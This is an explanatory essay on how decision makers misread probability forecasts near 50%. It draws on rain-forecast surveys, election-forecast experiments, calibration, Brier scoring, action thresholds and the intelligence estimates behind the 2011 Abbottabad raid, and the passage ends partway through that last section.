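# How decision makers misread probability forecasts near 50%

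## What a forecast of 55% says

A probability forecast gives the chance of a specified event as a number. For example, a weather service may forecast a 55% chance of rain tomorrow, or an election modeller may give a candidate a 55% chance of winning. Doctors, intelligence analysts and traders on prediction markets also use probability forecasts. A forecast between about 40% and 60% is near-even. It favours one outcome only slightly, and people who have to act on it often misread it.

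A 55% chance of rain is also a 45% chance of no rain. The second probability is called the complement, and the two always add up to 100%. Expressed as odds, this forecast is 11 to 9 in favor of rain.

If a good forecaster gives a 55% chance on 100 occasions, the forecast event should happen on about 55 of them and fail to happen on about 45, so a single failure is not surprising. The count will vary by chance. If the 100 events are independent, it will typically differ from 55 by about five and will almost always be between 45 and 65.

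Three days after announcing that a 2011 raid had killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama told an interviewer that "this was still a 55/45 situation", because nobody could be sure beforehand that bin Laden was in the house. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) asks how Obama conceived of that 55%, and whether the outcome could justify it. On the reading above, if he had ordered 100 raids on equally strong evidence, about 45 would not have found their target.

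### The chance, the size and the evidence

People often mistake the probability of an event for its size. This mistake is easy to make with elections because chances of winning and vote shares are both given as percentages. Suppose a modeller expects a candidate to finish half a point ahead, and the errors in her forecasts of the lead are normally distributed with a standard deviation of four points. The candidate then has a 55% chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of a two-party vote has a ten-point lead and, with the same errors, a chance of winning above 99%.

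The best evidence of this confusion comes from rain forecasts. In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). They offered three answers: that it will rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

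Two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the answer that a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The most popular answer there was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and people chose the answer about days as the least fitting. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, some people in Amsterdam thought the figure gave the amount of rain, and several in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

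People who read "55%" as the share of the day or region that will get rain treat rain as certain. Someone who expects rain for 55% of the day, for example, overlooks the 45% chance that the day will be dry.

Official explanations did not always help. The Dutch weather institute's website explained chances of 30% to 70% as "possible" and, in the next column, as "in some places", so a reader with a 55% forecast could reasonably conclude that the number referred to location rather than likelihood.

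How common the confusion is depends partly on how researchers ask about it. In 1980 Allan Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, and only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. A majority thought the forecast gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when it gave the chance at any one point, such as the reader's house. Murphy's team used longer answer options, which Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest may explain part of the gap. A later American study falls in between. Begley, in *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy*, reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her team questioned 450 college students, and that Joslyn estimates only about half the population understands a 20% chance of rain correctly.

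The misreading did not change behaviour much either. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain must be before people take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast said 55.9% on average, and those who thought it gave the share of the region that would get rain said 50.6%. All these studies used chances of 20% or 30%, so they show what sort of mistake people make, but not how many would make it at 55%.

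Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence to explain what the percentage refers to. For a 55% chance of rain, it might be "At least a trace of rain falls on 55 of every 100 occasions when forecasters give this number." This sentence need not replace the percentage. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, cites an experiment in which people understood a forecast better as "10%" than as "1 time in 10".

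A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and another, odd-looking coin has never been tossed. A sensible person puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both, and a bet on that toss is worth the same on either coin. If each coin then lands heads in 75 of 100 new tosses, the estimate for the untested coin should rise close to 75%, as Dawid notes of a similar case, while the estimate for the well-tested coin should rise only to about 50.2%. This difference in how far new evidence can shift the estimate matters a good deal to anyone who could wait and learn more.

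A forecast near 50% doesn't show that the forecaster knows little, and a forecast of 95% can be based on a hunch. A meteorologist may study satellite images and a computer model and conclude that the chance of rain is 55%. Someone who knows only that it rains on 55% of days in a town can give the same forecast every morning.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 55% chance happen about 55 times in 100, events given an 80% chance happen about 80 times in 100, and so on for other probabilities. The same idea applies to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event occurs. Le (2026) points out in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that contracts on the 2024 US presidential election traded near 62 cents on election night, and that reading this price as a 62% chance is safe only if contracts at 62 cents pay out about 62%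 of the time.

On political questions they do not quite. Le analysed 353 million trades on two exchanges and found political prices persistently too close to 50 cents. By his estimate a political contract at 70 cents a week before the result corresponds to a chance of about 83%. The same correction turns 55 cents into about 59%, so in the middle of the scale the distortion is small. (Both figures ignore any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", which Le estimates separately.)

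Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations with the rain that fell. Forecasts of 40% to 90% for the next day or two were well calibrated. But The Weather Channel seemed to avoid 50%, which it forecast 3,397 times, compared with 12,690 times for 40% and 11,535 for 60%. Most of the 60% forecasts were for eight or nine days ahead, where a computer set the number and human forecasters rarely changed it.

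Those long-range forecasts were poor, and a viewer who took 60% as a stronger warning of rain than 50% was wrong. In *TWC West*, a table by Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) covering the western United States over the next few years, rain followed 50% of the "50%" forecasts and only 46% of the "60%" ones. In *TWC East North Central*, their table for the upper Midwest, the figures were 50% and 39%.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 55% of days, someone who forecasts a 55% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide which day to hold a picnic. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) describes such forecasts as calibrated but not sharp, meaning they are not close to 0% or 100%.

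The Brier score takes account of both qualities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950, and in its usual modern form it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A 55% forecast scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 if the event happens and (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The last column below gives the average score over many events whose chance really is 55%.

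| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2500 |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.3700 |
| 100% | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4500 |

Whatever the true chance, the honest forecast has the best average score. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster has no control over the first part. The second is a penalty for stating anything other than *p*, and it grows with the square of the distance, which is why 90% scores so much worse than 60%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state something they did not believe. He wrote that anyone who hoped to beat it by stating only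 0% and 100%, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself".

Published scores do not all use the same scale. Brier added the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, which doubles the score, so a 55% forecast of rain scores 0.405 if it rains and 0.605 if it doesn't. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better.

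### Events that happen only once

Forecasters have records of thousands of days similar to tomorrow, but a particular raid or election has no such record, and some people doubt that a probability for such an event means anything. Those who define probability as a long-run frequency need a class of similar cases, and the choice of class can change the answer. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams he has failed or the share of other students who fail statistics, and the two will usually differ. The main alternative treats a probability as a degree of belief, measured by the bets a person would accept. Someone who gives an event 55% should be indifferent between $5.50 for certain and $10 if the event happens, and this works for one-off events as well as for rain. Critics object that this makes the number merely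 personal, so others need not care about it. Dawid largely accepts the betting view and denies that there is any true individual risk for a forecaster to estimate. He answers that a forecaster's numbers can still be tested together. If things she gives 55% happen about 55% of the time across many different questions, others have some reason to trust her next 55%. That test needs a long record, and Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, stress how hard it is to check the calibration of forecasts of American presidential elections, which happen only once every four years. The dispute is sharper still over the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, for which there is no record.

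Even people who accept that a one-off event can have a probability misread forecasts near 50% in three main ways. Some take 55% as a confident prediction that the event will happen. Others take it to mean "nobody knows" and ignore it as uninformative. Once the outcome is known, many treat the forecast as a pick and judge it right or wrong by whether the likelier outcome happened.

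## Reading 55%: how a slight lead becomes a confident call

A candidate with a 55% chance of winning is only a slight favourite, but a reader who inflates the forecast thinks she will win or is well ahead. Researchers have found that readers strongly inflate chances of about 75% or more. They have far fewer results for chances between 50% and 60%, and most of those show a small effect on average, although a minority of readers make a large mistake.

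### Turning a chance into a lead

A modeller can publish the same forecast in two ways. A chance forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as a 55% chance of winning. A margin forecast gives an expected amount, such as a lead of half a point. If the errors in the forecast lead follow a normal distribution centred on zero, one formula links the two:

chance of winning = Φ(expected lead ÷ standard deviation of the errors)

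Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The table extends the earlier example of a two-candidate race, where the errors had a standard deviation of four points.

| Chance of winning | Expected lead | Expected share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 50.0% |
| 55% | 0.5 points | 50.3% |
| 60% | 1.0 points | 50.5% |
| 75% | 2.7 points | 51.3% |
| 90% | 5.1 points | 52.6% |
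| 99% | 9.3 points | 54.7% |

Near 50%, each extra half-point of forecast lead adds about five percentage points to the chance of winning, so the chance looks much more decisive than the vote share it comes from. In 95% of elections, a favourite with a 55% chance would finish between a 7-point defeat and an 8-point victory. The favourite would win by more than five points about 13% of the time and lose by more than five points about 8% of the time.

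The chance of winning that a lead implies depends on the size of the forecast errors. A half-point lead means a 60% chance if the errors have a standard deviation of two points, and a 52.5% chance if it is eight. Basketball scores are harder to forecast than vote shares. In the forecasts for professional games described below, a one-point favourite had a 54% chance of winning and a ten-point favourite had 84%, which implies a standard deviation of about ten points. A 55% chance in basketball therefore corresponds to a lead of a little over one point.

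### What people infer from each format

Few readers can do this conversion in their heads, and they consistently err in the same direction. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, studied these mistakes using FiveThirtyEight's live forecasts of the 2016 American presidential election. In five waves between August and November, they recruited 1,244 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and estimated her forecast vote share. The rest saw the vote share and estimated the chance. The researchers asked participants to estimate the site's figures rather than make their own predictions, because people's hopes distort their predictions.

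People who saw that Clinton had about a 75% chance of winning guessed that the site gave her 60.6% of the vote, when it gave her 52.5%. They imagined a lead of about 21 points, when the forecast lead was 5. People who saw her vote share instead underestimated her chance of winning, guessing 59% when the site's figure was 74%. The same pattern appeared in all five waves. Urminsky and his co-authors call this gap between the two formats the chance-margin discrepancy. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* gives an example with a higher chance, in which people who read that Clinton had an 85% chance guessed on average that she would get 62% of the vote, when the forecast was 53%.

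The readers may have been right and FiveThirtyEight wrong, since forecasters disagreed in 2016 about how to turn vote shares into chances, and the Electoral College complicates the calculation. So Urminsky and colleagues also set a problem with a definite answer. They told 197 people about a jar of 99 red and green marbles in unknown proportions. Someone had drawn 20 marbles, returning each one before drawing the next, and a statistician had calculated the chance that most of the marbles in the jar were red and the expected excess of red over green. Participants saw one figure, estimated the other and earned up to a dollar for accuracy. If 11 of the 20 drawn marbles were red, for example, the chance of a red majority was 67% and the expected excess was 9 marbles. In all four versions of the problem, people who saw the chance overestimated the excess, and people who saw the excess underestimated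 the chance. The lowest chance was 67%, so the experiment didn't test how people read 55%.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran a larger experiment with 4,151 members of a survey panel at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Participants read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views and candidate B did not. The researchers randomly chose one of ten vote shares for A, between 45% and 55%, and showed participants the share, the matching chance of winning (from 13% to 87%) or both. Participants then said how certain they were about who would win, what share they expected A to get and how likely A was to win.

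People who saw only the chance of winning were 7 points more certain of the result, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who saw only the vote share. The widest reported gap in expected vote share was at the top of the range, where A had 55% of the vote. People who saw that share expected her to get 56.5%, while people who saw the matching chance, 87%, expected her to get 64.6%. Averaged over all ten values, seeing the chance raised the expected share by about 1.5 points.

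Actual voters in a crowded race made a similar mistake. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, surveyed 2,934 people in France in the first eight days of April 2022, just before the first round of the presidential election. They randomly assigned people to see no forecast or to see *The Economist*'s forecast as vote shares, as chances of reaching the second round, as phrases such as "very likely", or as some combination of these. People who saw no forecast already expected Emmanuel Macron to do far better than he did. Seeing only the chances raised estimates of his share by a further 4 points, while seeing only the vote shares lowered them by nearly 5. When people saw both, the two effects cancelled out, and people became better at naming the two candidates who would go through.

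The French study doesn't cover near-even forecasts. Macron was "extremely likely" to advance and Marine Le Pen "very likely", while the other three candidates in the survey were very or extremely unlikely to. Seeing the chances mostly had no detectable effect on the vote shares readers expected for those three. If readers had simply mistaken chances for vote shares, their estimates for these candidates should have dropped sharply.

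### Nate Silver's objections

Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, attacked the study by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes on the site's podcast in 2018 and later on Twitter. He argued that a forecast of a candidate's chance of winning gives people a better sense of an election than a forecast of vote share does, and that the experiment had found people to be underconfident, the opposite of its headline claim. He thought the paper should not have been published.

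His main objection rests on the question about likelihood. Participants who read that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning on average put her likelihood of winning at 69.9%. Those who read that she had 55% of the vote put it at 59.6%. So people who saw the chance of winning were too cautious, but closer to the right answer than people who saw the vote share.

Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers, agreed in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that forecasts of the chance of winning convey slightly more accurately whether a candidate will win, and that people judge the likelihood badly from a vote share. But he said the paper's claim was about confusion, not accuracy. Among people who saw only the chance, 8.6% reported it as the vote share, while only 0.6% of those who saw the share made the reverse mistake. In an article for Good Authority,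 a political science website, he added that even people who had seen the chance were far from stating it accurately.

The two sides were scoring different answers. Participants who saw the candidate's chance of winning estimated that chance better than those who saw her vote share, but they estimated her vote share worse. Their answers were also inconsistent. As a group, they expected her to get 64.6% of the vote, which by the study's own conversion gives a chance of winning above 99.9%, yet they put that chance at 69.9%. Silver was right that the experiment does not show people overestimating the chance itself. But he could not treat the 69.9% as a reliable measure of what they believed, because 38% of all participants wrote the same number for the vote share and the likelihood of winning, and some of them may have been giving a vote share both times.

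The podcast hosts also doubted, with reason, that 55% of the vote with a margin of error of 2 points matches an 87% chance of winning. Messing's published calculation starts from 20 simulated polls whose results have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. He used that spread to calculate the chance, but he based the margin of error on the average of the 20 polls, which is much more precise. A reader who took the 2-point margin literally would conclude that a candidate on 55% was almost certain to win, and that a candidate on 51% had an 84% chance rather than 59%. The participants paid no attention to the margin of error, so the slip probably did not change their answers. But the closest races in the experiment were near-even only if the chance is calculated from the spread of the individual polls.

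Critics objected just as much to the researchers' claim about turnout. The researchers had 1,171 people play a game in which each player started with $15, joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a random vote share and a random chance of winning. Voting fell as the chance of winning moved away from 50%, but the vote share made no detectable difference. Turnout was about 3.4 percentage points lower for a team with a 70% chance, which scales to a drop of less than one point at 55%.

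Staying home was usually the sensible choice in that game. Westwood and colleagues calculate that a vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, which happens only when the odds are very close to even. So the players who stopped voting when one team was well ahead may not have misread anything. The format of a forecast also didn't change what people said they would do in real elections. In the Pew experiment, about 93% said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, and Urminsky's team found no significant difference in intentions among 226 people tested four days before the 2016 election. Messing acknowledged in the same Good Authority article that nobody had shown that forecasts kept enough Democrats at home in 2016 to change the result.

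### Between 50% and 60%

Urminsky and colleagues ran the most direct tests of close contests. In October 2017 they showed 221 people forecasts for four professional basketball games, two of them near-even. Houston had a 54% chance of beating Charlotte and was favoured by one point, and New York had a 59% chance of beating Brooklyn and was favoured by 2.5 points. People who saw the win probabilities overestimated the winning margin in all four games, so even a 54% forecast made a game look less close than it was. Those who saw the margins instead underestimated the win probabilities in three games, but their error in the 54% game was too small to distinguish from chance.

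The researchers then let 418 people bet up to $5 on a game, with $3 back for every $1 on the winner. The favourite had a 56% chance in one game and a 91% chance in the other. At 91%, people shown the probability put $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, and people shown the point spread put $1.62 more. At 56%, the figures were 28 cents and 11 cents, a difference that could easily be noise. These small gaps mean people split their money almost evenly, whereas someone who took a 56% chance as a confident call would have staked most of the $5 on the favourite.

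A different kind of experiment does find that people inflate 55%, and it allows an estimate of how much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave 500 people a single clue about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. The clues came in 16 strengths. A clue that points the right way 55% of the time should leave a person 55% sure. People became too sure when the clue was right 50% to 60% of the time, and not sure enough when it was right more than about two thirds of the time. The estimated switch from one error to the other came at 64%. People treated very weak clues as if they were twice as strong.

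"Twice as strong" sounds alarming, but near 50% it amounts to little. The researchers measure strength in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour, and fit the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

A 55% clue has odds of 11 to 9 and a strength of 0.20 in log odds. The curve raises that to 0.26, which corresponds to 56.5%. A 51% clue becomes 51.9%, and a 60% clue becomes 60.9%. By this estimate, an average person who should be 55% sure is about 1.5 percentage points too sure.

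The same researchers found that prices in a sports betting market and in stock options moved too much when little information was arriving and too little when a lot was, so the habit extends beyond small-stakes laboratory experiments. Their participants, however, had to work out a probability from a clue. Someone who reads "55%" in a newspaper has less to work out and may make smaller errors of this kind, or different ones.

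The problem looks worse when people describe probabilities in words. In 2020 the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain to choose the best description for events with various probabilities. Half of them described something with a 50% chance as "likely" and only 17% as "unlikely", although the two words fit equally well. Most people evidently know that 50% is the middle, because when YouGov asked for a score out of 10 for "50/50", the average was 5.04, and 84% of those who answered gave exactly 5. They may call a 50% chance "likely" to mean only that it could well happen. But the next reader may take "likely" to mean 70% or more, which is one reason why some official bodies publish fixed meanings for such words.

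### The subjective-probability curve

People can repeat a number correctly and still act as though it were a different one. Yang, Hedayati and Kay measured this with bets in *Subjective Probability Correction for Uncertainty Representations*. They showed ten forecasts for an invented Senate race to 306 people, a sample chosen to match the American population. The chances of winning ranged from 10% to 90%, and two were near-even, at 46% and 54%. One group read the chance and the likely vote share in a sentence, and the other saw a histogram of possible vote shares with the winning part coloured in.

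For each forecast, participants made ten choices between a coin flip that paid 100 coins for heads and a bet that paid between 50 and 1,000 coins if candidate A won. The coin flip is worth 50 coins on average. If A has a 55% chance of winning, a bet that pays 90 coins is worth 49.5 on average and one that pays 100 is worth 55, so someone who wants the most coins should take the flip in the first case and bet on A in the second. The prize at which a person switches from the flip to the bet shows the probability they are acting on.

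The researchers summarised the choices with a curve that has two parameters:

Φ⁻¹(probability acted on) = intercept + slope × Φ⁻¹(stated probability)

Φ⁻¹ reverses the Φ in the earlier formula. An accurate reader has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and a negative intercept lowers all of them. For the average participant, the intercept was −0.34 in both groups, and the slope was 2.44 for sentences and 1.58 for histograms. The table shows what these values imply, and what the curve for sentences would give if the intercept were 0.

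| Stated chance | Acted on, sentence | Acted on, histogram | Sentence, with the intercept set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 55% | 49% | 44% | 62% |
| 60% | 61% | 52% | 73% |
| 75% | 90% | 77% | 95% |

On the fitted curve, people bet on a 55% chance as though it were 49% after reading a sentence and 44% after seeing a histogram. They start to inflate the chance at about 59% for sentences and 72% for histograms, and the inflation grows quickly above those points.

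If candidate A has a 55% chance of winning and B has 45%, the curve for sentences implies that people would bet on A as though she had a 49% chance and on B as though he had 26%. No belief about the race can explain why those add up to only 75%, so the intercept probably reflects a dislike of betting on the election. Yang's team suggest that a coin flip may feel more tangible than a made-up election, and some participants took the flip every time.

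Setting the intercept to zero is one way to remove that dislike, and it turns 55% into 62%, a moderate inflation. But the slope may also overstate how badly people misread the forecast. When the researchers coded a sample of participants' descriptions of their strategies, about 47% had considered only the candidate's chance, not the size of the prize. One explained that he had chosen the coin flip because it had a greater chance of winning. Someone who always backs whichever side is above 50%, however small the prize, will seem to act on an extreme probability even if they read the number correctly, so 62% is better treated as an upper estimate.

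Yang and colleagues then used the curve to correct the forecasts. If people act on 19% as though it were much less, a forecaster could display a higher number so that they act on 19%. For forecasts written as sentences, that number was 41%. In a second experiment, 603 new participants saw corrected forecasts. The average gap between the stated probability and the one people acted on fell from about 13 points to between 5 and 7 for sentences, and from about 9 points to about 6 for histograms.

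The correction may improve bets, but it would make near-even forecasts misleading. The formula displays 41% for a true chance of 19%, 58% for 55%, and 75% for 90%. A reader who takes the numbers at face value would see a close race where one candidate was a clear underdog. A forecaster whose calibration others will check also cannot publish 41% for events that happen 19% of the time. The researchers discuss the objection that the correction amounts to lying, and suggest showing the original and corrected forecasts together or explaining the adjustment. They also mention that adding the words "low confidence" to a forecast had an effect similar to widening its distribution. Those words would leave the published number unchanged.

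### Why readers inflate

Some people mistake a candidate's chance of winning for a vote share, because opinion polls have taught voters to read a percentage beside a candidate's name that way. Of the Pew participants who saw only a chance, 8.6% gave a figure within a point of it as the expected vote share. Showing both the chance and the vote share cut this to 2.1%. At 55% the mistake hardly moves the average estimate, because 55% is only about five points above the correct share. If one reader in twelve makes it, the average rises by less than half a point. But a reader who makes it takes a toss-up for a near-certain ten-point win.

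Confusion with vote shares cannot fully explain the misreading, because people also inflated point spreads and marbles, which are not percentages. Another possible explanation is that people have a poor idea of how wide the errors are. In the Pew experiment, the margin of error made no difference to any answer. Converting a chance into a lead, or a lead into a chance, requires a sense of the errors.

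If people imagine forecast errors as much wider than they are, they will think that a 75% chance requires a big lead and that a small lead gives hardly any advantage. People made both mistakes in the 2016 data. Those who saw a 75% chance imagined a lead of 21 points, which would be right if the standard deviation were about 31 points. Those who saw a lead of about 5 points guessed a 59% chance, which would be right if the standard deviation were about 23 points. FiveThirtyEight's figures imply a standard deviation of about 8 points. Urminsky and colleagues mention the possibility that people reason consistently from a wrong distribution, but don't test it.

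If so, much of the exaggeration is in the expected margin, not the probability of winning. A reader could see a 55% chance, believe it, and still picture a four-point lead where the forecast had one point. A recount would badly surprise her, but the mistake would not affect a bet on who wins.

Participants in the Pew experiment may also have instead estimated the share that candidate A would get if she won. That would explain only a little of the excess. With an 87% chance of winning and the errors the researchers assumed, A's average share in the elections she wins is about 56%, but participants said 64.6%.

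Hopes also affect how people read a forecast, and they can have the most influence near 50%, where either result is easy to imagine. Westwood and colleagues suggest that whether a person sees a 60% chance as high may depend on whether they want the event to happen. Their small follow-up with 178 people used chances of 41% and 58%. Respondents gave a vote share 13 points smaller and a chance of victory 15 points lower when the forecast put the candidate they disagreed with ahead. That comparison mixes the effect of the forecast with loyalty to a candidate, so it does not show how much anyone overestimated the 58% chance.

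Finally, many people round a probability to "will happen", "won't happen" or "could go either way", and their cutoffs determine how they read a 55% forecast. A cutoff at 50% turns 55% into "will happen", and the participants in Yang's experiment who always backed the side with the better chance behaved this way. Others set a higher cutoff, including one who said he bet when the candidate had "better than 70%". A higher cutoff fits most of the results from close contests, where people inflated a chance of 84% or 91% but treated 56% as though neither side had an advantage. People with a cutoff at 70% will not mistake a 55% forecast for a confident call, but they will ignore it, which is also a mistake when a few points of probability should change their decision.

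## Deciding on a forecast near 50%

A few points of probability should change some decisions and not others, depending on the costs. Take a fruit grower who can pay to cover her crop on a cold night. Covering costs C, and an uncovered crop loses L if there is a frost. If the chance of frost is *p*, leaving the crop uncovered costs her *p* × L on average over many such nights, while covering it costs C every time. Covering is cheaper when

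*p* > C ÷ L

The ratio C ÷ L is her action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. The table gives examples in which a frost would cost her 100.

| Cost of covering | Threshold | Forecast | Average cost if she covers | Average cost if she does not | Better choice | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 10 | 45 | cover | 35 |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 10 | 55 | cover | 45 |
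| 50 | 50% | 45% | 50 | 45 | do not cover | 5 |
| 50 | 50% | 55% | 50 | 55 | cover | 5 |

If a frost would cost a grower 100 and covering her crop costs 10, she should cover it at a 45% chance of frost as well as at 55%. Leaving it bare at 45% because a frost is "unlikely" would cost her 35 more on average than covering it. If covering costs 50, she should cover the crop at 55% but not at 45%, though the wrong choice at either forecast would cost her only 5 more on average.

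Whether a forecast is above or below 50% matters to the decision only when protection costs half as much as the loss, L. Even then, a wrong choice costs little on average when the forecast is close to 50%. The average cost of a wrong choice is L multiplied by the distance between the forecast and the threshold for buying protection, whatever that threshold is.

By the same arithmetic, inflating a forecast slightly can do only limited damage. Someone who reads 55% as 62% chooses wrongly only if her threshold lies between those numbers, and then she loses at most 7 on average for every 100 at stake. Someone who treats a 55% chance as a near-certainty can lose much more. If covering a possible loss of 100 costs 90, she will pay 90 to avoid an average loss of 55.

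In practice, the threshold doubles if the covers save only half the crop, and it falls if a frost would bankrupt the grower, because the loss then counts for more than its price. Many precautions cost little compared with the losses they prevent, including smoke alarms, flood defences and, on some views, safeguards against AI disasters, so their thresholds are far below 50%. People often wait for a higher probability than that. People in Gigerenzer's survey wanted a 50% to 56% chance of rain before taking an umbrella, which makes sense only if carrying one is about half as bad as getting wet.

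### "Fifty-fifty" as not knowing

Someone who takes 50% to mean "nobody knows" has no probability to compare with a threshold for acting, and may do nothing by default. Researchers have found survey respondents using the number this way. When asked to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people answered exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to the way the surveys asked the question. It appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options printed on it. They concluded that some people had written 50 to express "fifty-fifty", meaning they had no idea.

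Such answers can badly distort an average. If four people in five think a risk is 5% and the fifth writes 50 because she doesn't know, the average is 14%, nearly three times the others' estimate. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) therefore looked for ways to reassign the surplus 50% answers to other probabilities.

These surveys tested people who were giving probabilities, so they don't measure how many readers take a forecaster's 50% to mean "I don't know." Stating the probability as a number seems to help. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people and found fewer 50% answers of this kind when the message included a number, with or without words, than when it used words alone.

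Decision makers who suspect that a 50% forecast means the analyst doesn't know are sometimes right. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) cites work by Paul Lehner and colleagues in which intelligence estimates that gave an event a 50% chance were especially inaccurate. Some analysts may have written 50% because they had no better estimate.

Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* shows that the same 50% probability can describe different states of knowledge. The writer asks someone for the chance that a fair coin will land heads. He flips the coin, covers it and asks again, then looks at it without showing it and asks a third time. People answer "50–50" each time, with growing reluctance. They are right each time, because they have learned nothing about how the coin landed. But by the third question the writer knows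 the answer, so asking him would be better than betting.

As with the tossed and untossed coins, the evidence behind a 50% should make no difference to a choice that someone must make now. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue this with an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds red and black in an unknown mix. Most people will pay extra to draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. If the prize is for red, they seem to think that red is less than 50% likely in the second urn, and if it is for black, they seem to think the same of black, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

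A preference for known odds may sometimes be justified. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that jurors should have reliable evidence before they convict, even if guilt is probable. Some people would ask the same of a government that is about to use force. This supports demanding good evidence before acting, but it doesn't justify lowering a 50% estimate to 40%.

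The amount of evidence behind a forecast matters a great deal when the decision can wait. Suppose covering a crop costs 50, a frost would cost 100, and two growers each have a 55% forecast of frost next week. The first grower's forecaster has studied all the available evidence, and tomorrow's update will be either 54% or 56%. The second grower's forecaster has studied very little of it, and tomorrow's update is equally likely to be 90% or 20%.

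The first grower gains nothing by waiting, since neither update would change her decision. The second will cover the crop at a cost of 50 if the forecast rises to 90%, and leave it bare at an average cost of 20 if the forecast falls to 20%. Her average cost is then 35, so waiting saves her 15, minus whatever the delay costs. If covering cost only 10, neither grower would gain by waiting, because even a 20% chance would justify covering the crop.

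Friedman and Zeckhauser use "responsiveness" to mean how much an estimate could change as new information arrives, and they want intelligence analysts to state it beside the probability. They prefer it to the usual labels of low, medium or high confidence, which describe how good the evidence is but not whether more is coming. As a check, they note that the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, has to equal the present one. For example, a forecaster who says 55% today and expects to say 70% next month should say 70% now.

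### The raid on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser take their account of the estimates largely from the journalist Mark Bowden. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chance that he was there as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most people in the room said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50-50.

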